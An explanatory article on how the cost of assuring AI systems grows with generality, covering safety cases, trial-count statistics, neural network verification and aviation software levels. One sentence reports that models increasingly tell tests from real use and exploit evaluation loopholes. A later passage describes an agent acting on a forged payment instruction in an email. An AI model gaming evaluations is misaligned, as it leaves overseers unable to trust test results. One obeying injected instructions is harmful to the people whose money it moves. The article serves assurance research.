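# How the cost of assuring AI systems grows with their generality, and how that cost shapes which systems are deployed

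## What is a safety case, who pays for it, and what makes a system general?

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have assured reactors, railways and aircraft for decades, and they now assure systems that rely on artificial intelligence. Some of these systems are narrow. A narrow perception module is a learned component with one fixed job, such as finding a runway in a camera image or a lesion in a scan. Other systems take on almost anything a user asks. The most general of these are general agents, which plan and act over many steps on open-ended tasks, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

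Assuring either kind of system takes time and money, and most people would expect the agent to require more of both. No dataset directly measures how the cost of assurance changes with generality, so researchers have to infer it from budgets in several industries, after first finding out what those budgets covered.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Assurance usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. This wording closely follows the definition in UK Defence Standard 00-56, which is the starting point for *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case's claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system that is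 either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts that people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Without an explanation of why passing a test should mean that people on the road are safe, the test score supports very little.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Cut down to six lines, it goes roughly like this:

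1. Claim: the detector is safe enough to trigger emergency braking on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.
2. Argument: the detector can cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by reporting one who is not there, so it is safe enough if both errors are rare enough.
3. Sub-claim: within 50 metres, it misses pedestrians at a rate of no more than 7%.
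4. Evidence: in 61,845 test images it missed 193 pedestrians, or 0.31%.
5. Sub-claim: within 80 metres, it makes false detections in no more than 0.1% of images.
6. Evidence: in 105,588 test images it made 13, or 0.012%.

Line 1 contains the operating domain, meaning the stated conditions under which the developers designed the system to work and for which they claim safety. (Car engineers call it the operational design domain.)

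A reviewer can challenge any of these lines. Line 2 fails if someone names another way for the detector to hurt people. Lines 4 and 6 can be criticized because every image came from a simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should put SMIRK in a real vehicle. The limit on false detections is much tighter than the limit on misses, which fits the team's hazard analysis. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but can do almost nothing if the car brakes hard for a traffic cone. The limit also ruled out using the detector alone, which made false detections in 0.42% of images, four times too many. The detector met the requirement only when combined with a second network that rejects unfamiliar input.

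### Compliance and certification

A developer can also show safety by complying with a prescriptive standard. The people who wrote the standard have already made the safety argument and set a test and a pass mark, such as a stopping distance for a vehicle approaching a dummy on a track at a given speed. The developer runs the test.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as part of a move away from this kind of regulation. According to Habli and colleagues, the reasoning was that a regulator can set the goal, but the people who build and run a plant know best how to reach it, especially in a field that changes faster than its standards. Safety cases spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

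Driverless cars came next, when a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for them in June 2026. Manufacturers' main duties are to run an audited safety management system, demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative, presenting the drafts that March, said they rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

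Developers can get a quote for a fixed test, but the cost of a safety case is harder to predict because they have to guess how much evidence will satisfy the reviewer. Habli and colleagues note that people expect more detail when the system and its setting are more critical, novel and uncertain.

Certification is a separate step, in which an authority or accredited body formally accepts that a system meets set requirements. The authority can base that decision on a safety case, on compliance with a prescriptive standard, or on both. A safety case can exist without a certificate. SMIRK's safety case went to academic peer reviewers, and because the system runs only in a simulator, there was nothing for a vehicle authority to approve.

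### The bill

Assurance cost is the total cost of building a safety case, getting it reviewed and keeping it valid, including the cost of delay. The table breaks it into parts, with examples from SMIRK and the UN driving rules where available.

| Part of the bill | Example | When it falls due | Who usually carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying requirements | Turning "safe" into limits such as 7% misses within 50 m | Once, then again if the use widens | Developer |
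| Hazard analysis | A workshop with all six organisations behind SMIRK | Once, then again if the use or setting changes | Developer, with help from the deployer |
| Testing | 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, cut to 25 that cover every pair of conditions | Every release | Developer |
| Documentation | 34 separate items of safety evidence | Once, with constant updates | Developer |
| Independent review | Audit of a car maker's safety management | At approval and at later audits | Regulator or accredited reviewer, who may charge the developer |
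| Monitoring after release | Recording and reporting performance on the road | As long as the system is in use | Developer or deployer |
| Rework after a change | Fresh tests and a revised argument for a retrained model | Every significant change | Whoever makes the change or has to live with it |
| Delay | Lost sales and idle staff while review drags on | Every approval | Developer, and customers who go without |

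In older engineering, most of this cost came early. Lee and colleagues describe how a traditional safety case is largely settled once the system passes validation, and then holds until the next redesign or certification cycle. Deployers of many AI products cannot count on that, because their products run on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After an update, the deployer's safety case describes the old version of the system. The cost of assurance therefore recurs, and it now falls on the deployer, who cannot control when the updates come.

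Who builds and checks a safety case is clearer than who ultimately pays for it. Lee and colleagues propose that developers and system owners build the case, government bodies or accredited third parties check it, and a registry keeps the approved versions for oversight bodies. Either taxpayers fund the checks or the developer pays for them through fees. An insurer pays out if an insured system causes harm despite the safety case, charges a premium for that risk, and may want its own evidence before quoting a price.

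Even a well-documented project rarely yields a reliable figure for the cost of assurance. SMIRK came out of a two-year project that covered building the system as well as assuring it, so assurance alone took less time. But the collaboration dated back to 2016, and the project started with knowledge that a newcomer would have had to acquire first. Borg and colleagues remark that the safety case was large even though they had kept the operating domain as small as they could.

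### What makes a system general

Generality here means how many tasks a system performs, how varied its operating conditions are and how wide its range of actions is. These often increase together, but a system can rank high on one and low on another. A translation program has one task but has to handle a huge variety of text. An AI financial adviser that only recommends trades handles the same questions as one that executes them, but has a much narrower range of actions.

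Criticality is how bad the consequences of a failure would be. It is separate from all three, and it often drives cost on its own, which is why aviation grades software by the severity of its possible failures. If a runway detector were moved from an airliner into a computer game, its criticality would drop to nearly nothing, but its generality would not change.

Four systems will do as reference points:

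| System | Tasks | Conditions | Actions | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detector | One | A short written list | Marks a runway in an image | Very high if the landing depends on it |
| Motorway driving system | A bundle of related driving tasks | One type of road, with changing traffic and weather | Steers, brakes, accelerates, signals | High |
| Chatbot | Very many | Whatever users type | Produces text | Usually low, high when someone acts on bad advice |
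| General agent | Very many, including long ones | Any website, file or program it can reach | Clicks, runs code, sends messages, changes records | Depends on what it has access to |

Developers can describe the runway detector's operating domain in a few lines. In the case study in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the domain is a landing in clear daylight, without fog or other bad weather, on a runway that has distinctive markings, is the only one in the approach path and is fully visible to the camera. The motorway system needs a longer description. The standard driving definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reproduces, covers environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road features, but nobody can list every situation a car might meet. The chatbot and the agent often have no such description.

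Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a different approach in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They score systems from 0 to 5 for generality, meaning the breadth of tasks and domains. They give a Waymo robotaxi a 2, and they give a 3 to both ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, an early agent. Both language models are now several generations old, but their equal scores still show that this measure misses some of what makes a system hard to assure, because an agent that can operate a computer plainly gives an assurance team more to worry about than a chatbot that cannot.

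The difference appears on another of their scales, efficacy, where the chatbot scores 2, the agent 3 and the robotaxi 4. Efficacy combines how much a system can change with how consequential its surroundings are, so the robotaxi scores highest partly because it drives through streets full of people. Combining the two is sensible for assessing risk, but someone comparing budgets would want to know whether the money was for the system's range of actions or its criticality.

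### One framework for narrow and general systems

Developers tend to argue for the safety of narrow and general systems quite differently. Habli and colleagues at the University of York designed their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument to cover both. Its top layer is an ethical argument about who gains from the system and who bears its risks. Below it is an argument that the whole system, including its backups, monitors and human overseers, stays sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. That argument rests on one about the AI model inside the system, with separate modules for purpose-specific and general-purpose models.

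With a purpose-specific model, the team starts from a hazard and works out how to train the model to reduce it. One York example is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, where a sudden change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug can badly harm the patient. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers changed the model's inputs, added a penalty for large dose changes and retrained it, and the rate fell to 8%.

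The team has no such starting point with a general-purpose model, because nobody has fixed what it is for. Its developers instead argue, for each capability, either that the model cannot cause some unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The safety cases that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends for the most capable models are of this kind. Under the York scheme, a company that builds ten safety-critical products on one general model would still need a system argument for each product, though it could presumably reuse much of the argument about the model.

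The BIG argument is a template with partial worked examples, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies on actual systems. They also say that arguments for frontier models have not yet had independent scrutiny. The BIG argument is useful for a study of cost because it uses the same system-level claim for both kinds of model.

### Spending and confidence

Cost at equal confidence is what it would cost to support equally strong safety claims about two different systems. Actual spending is what people pay to assure each one, and the two measures can differ widely. Suppose one firm spends five million euros assuring a runway detector and another spends the same on a chatbot. The first firm might be able to make a stronger claim, stating how often the detector will miss a runway within its written domain. The second might be able to say only that its testers tried for three months and found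 nothing alarming.

Even a narrow component can get much less assurance than it needs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) states that engineers often do little more than test neural networks on data held back from training. Such testing is cheap but, according to the paper, cannot be sufficient for an assurance case.

The cost of assuring a general system can be hard to estimate at all. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that the lack of a defined operating domain had made the risk of general models intractable to evaluate, because they have so many possible applications. If she is right, no budget would bring an unrestricted chatbot up to the standard of the runway detector, and the developer would have to narrow the safety claim before anyone could estimate the cost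 of supporting it. She proposes defining an operating domain for each application.

More testing may not close the gap either. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, but it costs as much to produce.

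An organisation can also spend heavily on a safety case and gain little confidence from it. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan drew attention to how a safety case can become a mere paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but admit that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

Raw budgets are therefore a poor guide to how generality affects the cost of assurance. A developer of a general system who settles for a weaker safety claim spends less. The most thoroughly assured narrow systems are in aircraft, cars and hospitals, where criticality raises spending. The cost of reaching a given level of confidence could rise steeply with generality even if actual spending stayed flat or fell.

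## Why would the cost of assurance grow with generality?

A team will probably pay more to reach a given level of confidence in a general agent than in a runway detector. The agent has more tasks to test, and each test costs more. The tasks can interfere with each other, nobody can write down correct behaviour for all of them, and the developer keeps updating the system. The agent's one advantage is that a single body of evidence can support many uses.

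### Counting clean trials

The simplest evidence that a system rarely fails is a long run of trials without a failure. Suppose the system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system with failure rate p would survive it at most 5% of the time:

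(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this rule to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, though driverless fleets have driven far more since.

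The figure of 275 million miles is the best case because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would mean observing about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

A car's injury rate is much easier to test than its death rate. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. The car is equally general in both calculations, and the formula has no term for generality. The mileage differs only because deaths are rarer than injuries.

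Generality matters because trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand frames from one landing video, for example, are nowhere near 30,000 independent trials. Kalra and Paddock contrast the driverless car with a curtain airbag. Engineers can define the airbag's operating conditions and recreate them in a laboratory, inflating it across a range of temperatures and impacts. Nobody can do that for the open road, so developers have to test driverless cars by driving them on it.

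### Failure rates too low to test

The most commonly quoted target for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and that system is one of many on board.

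Nobody can run tests long enough to confirm that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see such a system fail once. They would wait 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

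Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement does not help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the airliner standard, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where testers spent almost 12 times as long to make the average time between failures 3.6 times longer.

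They also worked out that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for some period without failing, should give it even odds of running for the same period again without failing. To give it even odds of running safely for a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours. Anyone who is that confident after a shorter period must be relying on something other than the program's record.

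Engineers have other grounds for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini mention a design's simplicity and its close similarity to a trusted older one, though they thought both gave less support for software than for machinery. General systems are at a disadvantage on both grounds, because a newly trained model that writes code, books flights and reads contracts is not a simple design, and its developers usually cannot show that it differs only slightly from the previous one.

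Standards writers have accepted the basic limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s went further and told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

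### One claim per task, or one for the average

Testers can reach a level of one in 10,000, so it is a fair target for comparing a narrow system with a general one. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each trial of the perception component costs $0.10. The agent handles 200 types of task. Each of its trials costs $50, because the agent may work for an hour and someone then has to check the result.

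| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The detector fails less than once in 10,000 images | 30,000 | $3,000 |
| The agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, averaged over its usual mix | 30,000 | $1.5 million |
| The agent meets that limit on each of its 200 task types, with a separate claim for each | 6 million | $300 million |
| The agent meets that limit on all 200 types, with 95% confidence in the whole set | 16.6 million | About $830 million |

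The third claim costs 100,000 times as much to test as the first, because it covers 200 times as many task types and each trial costs 500 times as much. The fourth costs even more. Each of the 200 separate claims has a 5% chance of passing a system that should have failed, so the chance of at least one wrong pass can be far higher than 5%. To hold the overall risk at 5%, the team has to test each task type about 83,000 times.

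The price of each trial may matter more than the number of trials. Copies of a software agent are cheaper than copies of a flight computer, so a developer can run thousands at once and will run out of money before time. But Butler and Finelli noted that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. A detector's answer can be checked instantly against an image's label. Checking a 40-page contract review could take a lawyer an afternoon, which would make $50 per trial far too low.

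Few developers would choose to spend $300 million when a $1.5 million option is available. But the average can hide a task type that fails often. Suppose all 200 task types are equally common, 199 of them never fail, and the last fails once in every 50 attempts. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000. If the faulty task is paying suppliers, a company that bought the agent only to pay suppliers would see a failure rate 200 times the average. A rarer task, making up one ten-thousandth of all use, could fail every time without pushing the average above the limit.

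Averages also go out of date when the mix of tasks changes. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. They observed that operating systems crash far more at some sites than at others.

Good results on 199 of the tasks are some evidence about the last, since one model does them all and the tasks may have a lot in common. Quantifying that evidence requires a measure of how similar two tasks are. Littlewood and Strigini wanted such a measure for software projects and found none. They asked how similar, if at all, building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system. It is just as hard to say how much an agent's record of booking hotels should increase confidence in its ability to book surgery.

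Most developers would presumably make more than one claim but fewer than 200. If only ten of the task types could do serious harm, separate claims for those ten would cost $15 million. The number of tasks that need expensive evidence would then depend on how critical the agent's tasks are.

### Combinations of tasks

Testing tasks one at a time misses failures that occur only when a system combines tasks. An agent that only summarises email may be safe, and so may one that only pays invoices. But an agent that does both can read an email containing a forged payment instruction and act on it.

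A set of 200 task types contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, or twice as many if the order matters. It also contains 1.3 million groups of three. At 30,000 trials per pair and $50 per trial, testing all 19,900 pairs to the one-in-10,000 standard would cost almost $30 billion.

No sensible team would do this, because the tasks in most pairs are unrelated. Translating a menu is unlikely to affect how the agent sorts a spreadsheet. Testers can also cover many pairs in one run, as SMIRK's developers did with their 25 scenarios. This lets them look for problems with fewer runs, but testing each combination once or twice gives very little evidence of how often it fails.

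The team still has to argue that the pairs it skipped are harmless. In conventional engineering, it can base that argument on the design. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few components interact and their failures affect each other in simple ways. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting separate functions on separate hardware, so that a fault in one cannot easily reach another. They also noticed that the aircraft industry was planning to do the opposite and run all of a plane's software on a few large computers.

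A single neural network is the extreme case of that integration. All 200 tasks run through the same weights, so nothing separates reading email from making payments unless the developer builds a barrier outside the model. How one task can affect another also depends on what actions the agent can take. If it can only write text, one task can affect another only through what a person does with the text. An agent that can save files and change records can make a change during one task that causes problems in a different task a week later.

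### No complete definition of a correct answer

These calculations assume that testers can recognise a failure. SMIRK's testers could, because a pedestrian was either in the image or not. Nobody has written a comparable test for "handle my correspondence while I'm away". Two careful people could read the same reply to a difficult client and disagree about whether the agent had failed.

Under the zero-failure rule, a tester needs more clean trials when graders miss some failures. If graders notice only a fraction s of the failures, a system with failure rate p shows failures at the rate sp, so the tester needs about 3/(sp) clean trials instead of 3/p. The number of trials doubles if graders catch half of the failures and grows tenfold if they catch a tenth. If nobody knows what fraction they catch, a clean record does not support any particular bound on the failure rate.

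Proof needs a definition of correctness even more than testing does, because somebody has to state the property mathematically. It also needs a definition of the inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why this is hard for language models. To prove that a model always has some property, a verifier must establish it for every input in a domain. If the domain is all text up to a certain length, its size grows exponentially with that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten fragments. Verification becomes feasible only if someone can describe the domain by rules that let a program analyze all the inputs together.

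Researchers have done this for language by choosing a very narrow question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark on whether a chatbot can tell that a user is asking if it is human, so that it can answer honestly. The benchmark's designers took such questions, generated rewordings, and converted each sentence into 30 numbers. They drew a box around the numbers for each group of rewordings. The verifier has to prove that a small network gives the right label to every point in the box.

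The network has one hidden layer of 128 units and would sit in front of a larger model as a filter. A proof would therefore cover the filter but not the chatbot's replies. It also would not establish that every natural rewording falls inside the box. Littlewood and Strigini warned more generally, long before chatbots, that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

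### What it takes to prove something about a network

Proving that a neural network has a property can take a lot of computation, even when the property is precisely defined. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear function, and standard algorithms can check a property of it quickly. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units.

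Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every network, and the worst cases can take time that grows exponentially with the number of units. They tried their method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Each has 300 ReLUs, so a verifier that tried every case could face 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases.

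Their program, Reluplex, avoided most of that work by considering a unit's on and off cases separately only when it had to. It proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. Some of the original ACAS Xu checks still took days, and a few never finished. By 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual contest for these tools, were allowing 116 seconds for each of those checks.

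Much of the progress since then has come from approximation. Instead of computing a network's outputs exactly, a verifier computes a range that certainly contains them. If the whole range is safe, the property holds. If not, the property may be false, or the range may just be too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and add x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only ranges adds two ranges of −2 to 2 and gets −4 to 4. In a deep network, this overestimate can grow with every layer.

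Better methods track such cancellations but use more memory, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify GPU memory as the practical limit. When the range is still too wide, the verifier can split the problem into smaller pieces and try again, which brings back the exponential worst case.

The benchmarks in the 2025 contest and in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, show what sizes researchers now attempt. These are some of the networks that both contests included:

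| Network's job | Parameters | Inputs that vary | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying that a controller stays safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety holds everywhere in a bounded set of states |
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is right across stated ranges of flight conditions |
| Image classification by a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives tiny changes to one image |
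| Generating road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The pictured vehicle is about as far away as requested |
| Image classification by VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,000 | The label survives changes to one or more pixels of one image |

These are the sizes that researchers entered, and the tools do not solve every problem. In 2025 the winning tool solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the contest, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

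Verification is less advanced than the parameter counts suggest. Only the smallest networks in the table were checked for a property that has to hold across a whole set of states. For VGGNet-16, each successful proof covers only one photograph and slight variations of it. The transformers share their basic architecture with language models, but their designers shrank them to two or three layers to make verification possible. These small transformers classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

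*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports verifying transformers with up to 265,000 parameters, taking about 54 seconds per sample for the largest. *Veriphi* (2026) covers a network with 105.8 million parameters that plans cargo logistics for Airbus. Its verifier averaged 2.6 seconds per problem, but it could confirm that the plan withstood 5% changes to the inputs in only four of ten sampled problems. Even small modern language models are much larger than these networks, with billions of parameters.

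Writing a verifier has become much easier. Stony Brook researchers had Anthropic's coding agent write the tool that came second in 2026, which took two months. But neural network verification itself is as hard as before, and Ladner and colleagues still call it an open problem. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), developers must either restrict themselves to the kinds of model that verifiers can handle or accept that no certificate exists for some conditions.

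The work needed to verify a network depends on its size, the number of inputs and the breadth of the property being verified. All three tend to be greater for general systems, but generality is only loosely related to them. For example, VGGNet-16 performs one narrow task but has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network.

### Evidence that expires

A clean test record applies to the version that the team tested. Any later change, even one that fixes a known fault, may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini put no upper limit on the damage a bad fix can do, and thought the team could regain confidence only by running the new version for a long time without trouble. They cited evidence that some large systems reach a stage where the next fix is as likely to make the system worse as better.

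A history of safe updates gives only limited assurance about the next one. In a formula given by Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten releases that met their safety targets, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next one will miss its target. The calculation also assumes that the releases are alike, which is doubtful if each adds new abilities.

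Updates would be expensive for any system, but generality raises their cost in two ways. A system with 200 uses has 200 sources of complaints and feature requests, and so more reasons to change. If one network does everything, retraining it to improve one task can also alter how it performs the other 199. In the earlier example, a company with 200 separate detectors could fix one and retest it for $3,000. The agent's developer would have to spend $1.5 million to renew even the claim about the average, and $300 million to renew the separate claims. With monthly updates, the annual cost would be $18 million for the claim about the average and $3.6 billion for the separate claims.

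Developers can reduce this cost by showing that a change leaves most behaviour unchanged, which is easier when the system's parts are separate. How well they can do this for a retrained model is an open question, and much of the cost depends on the answer.

### When one general system costs less

So far the comparison has been unfair to general systems. Two hundred narrow systems would each need their own requirements, hazard analysis and independent review, while a general system could share much of that work across its uses. Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that producing several things together costs less than producing them separately. The reusable argument about the model in the York scheme would be one example.

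A simple cost function shows when sharing pays off. Let k be the number of uses, or contexts, that need their own evidence.

Cost of one general system = F + k·c + m·d

Cost of k narrow systems = k·(f + b)

F is the fixed cost of assuring the general model, c is the cost of evidence for each context, m is the number of pairs of contexts that need checking together, and d is the cost of checking one pair. Each narrow system has its own fixed cost f, and b is the cost of testing it in its single context. The general system is cheaper when

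F + m·d < k·(f + b − c)

The left side is the cost of the general system before anyone assesses an individual use, plus the cost of interactions. The right side is the saving per use multiplied by the number of uses. If evidence for one use of the general system costs more than a whole narrow system, the saving is negative and the general system costs more however many uses it has.

This example uses invented figures. As in the testing example, c is $1.5 million and b is $3,000. Each narrow system has fixed costs of $2.5 million, and the general model has fixed costs of $20 million. One pair in ten needs checking, at $100,000 a pair.

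| Uses | One general system | Separate narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $35 million | $25 million |
| 100 | $220 million | $250 million |
| 200 | $519 million | $501 million |

The general system is cheaper for anything between 23 and 179 uses. Below that range, the $20 million is spread over too few products. Above it, checking interactions costs too much, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of uses while the saving grows only in proportion to the number of uses. The upper limit depends heavily on how many pairs need checking. If only one pair in 20 did, the general system would be cheaper by about $81 million at 200 uses. A developer who can cheaply rule out interactions therefore has much more to gain from generality than one who cannot.

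The function may understate the cost of assuring narrow systems because it treats them as independent. That is reasonable for a runway detector and a skin-lesion classifier in different buildings. But 20 narrow components in one vehicle do interact, so the m·d term should apply to them as well as to the general system.

It also assumes that c is finite, meaning that some amount of money would buy the required confidence for each use. That may be false where nobody can define correct behaviour. Khlaaf's argument about missing operating domains implies that c has no finite value until someone narrows the use.

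Updates can reverse the result. At 100 uses, the general system initially costs about $31 million less to assure than 100 narrow systems. If a customer then needs a fix for one task, the owner of the narrow systems can assure the affected system again for $2.5 million. If retraining voids the evidence for every use, the general system's developer has to spend almost $200 million, even without repeating any of the fixed work. The general system is cheaper again if every use needs the change, such as a defence against a newly discovered attack. Its developer still pays about $200 million, but the owner of the narrow systems has to update all 100 and assure them again, for $250 million.

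## What do aviation software budgets show?

The dollar figures in those examples were invented. Aviation has real ones, because its suppliers have spent decades writing software to a standard that grades each program by the harm it could do. American and European regulators both accept the current version, DO-178C, as a way to show that software meets airworthiness rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in its guidance document *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

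### Five levels

Before anyone writes code, engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft and the people in it if the software failed. The worst outcome sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot keep flying and land safely | 71 | Tests of each condition inside a decision |
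| B | Hazardous: safety margins shrink a lot, or a few occupants suffer serious or fatal injuries | 69 | Tests of both outcomes of every decision, more independent reviews |
| C | Major: margins shrink significantly, or the crew's workload rises significantly | 62 | Detailed requirements with tests for each, and tests that run every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some inconvenience | 26 | Plans, general requirements and tests of them, quality assurance |
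| E | None | 0 | |

A lot of money depends on the severity assessment. Boeing's assessment of one flight-control function on the 737 MAX became notorious after two crashes.

Three of the activities behind these objectives account for much of the argument about cost. The first is traceability. Engineers link every requirement for the whole system to the more detailed requirements below it, then to the code and the tests. They also follow the links backwards, and if a piece of code leads to no requirement, the team has to remove or justify it, because the software is supposed to do what its requirements state and nothing else.

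Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise a program's code. Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or a maintenance switch is on. At level C, one test that makes the reversers deploy is enough, because it runs every statement. Level B needs a second test, in which they stay shut. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. That takes at least four tests. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC takes at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

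Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. The checker can sit at the next desk and work for the same company.

At level A, 43 of the 71 objectives concern verification. The number of objectives doesn't measure spending, but staffing on one project also suggests that verification is a large share of the work. Between 2013 and 2017, a Brazilian company wrote level A software for a fly-by-wire system, in which computers move an aircraft's control surfaces. The project had 45 people during coding and 55 during verification. Much of verification is reading. Verocel, a firm that verifies avionics software, has data on 13 projects totalling 250,000 lines of code. Engineers found 77% of the problems in these projects by reviewing or analysing the material, and the rest through tests and coverage checks.

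### Lines of code per day

The most quoted cost figures come from a 2009 report that Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, wrote for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. It estimated the cost of certifying a future generation of aircraft radios. *Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018) gives the report's ranges for how many lines of code a developer produces per day at each level. The last column converts these ranges into effort for a 10,000-line program.

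| Level | Lines per person per day | Person-days for 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 830–3,300 |
| B | 8–20 | 500–1,250 |
| C | 15–40 | 250–670 |
| D | 25–64 | 160–400 |

The rates look low because the days include all the work around the code. At 220 working days a year, a level A program takes up to 15 person-years and a level D program takes less than two. Level A takes five to eight times as much effort as level D when slow projects are compared with slow ones and fast with fast.

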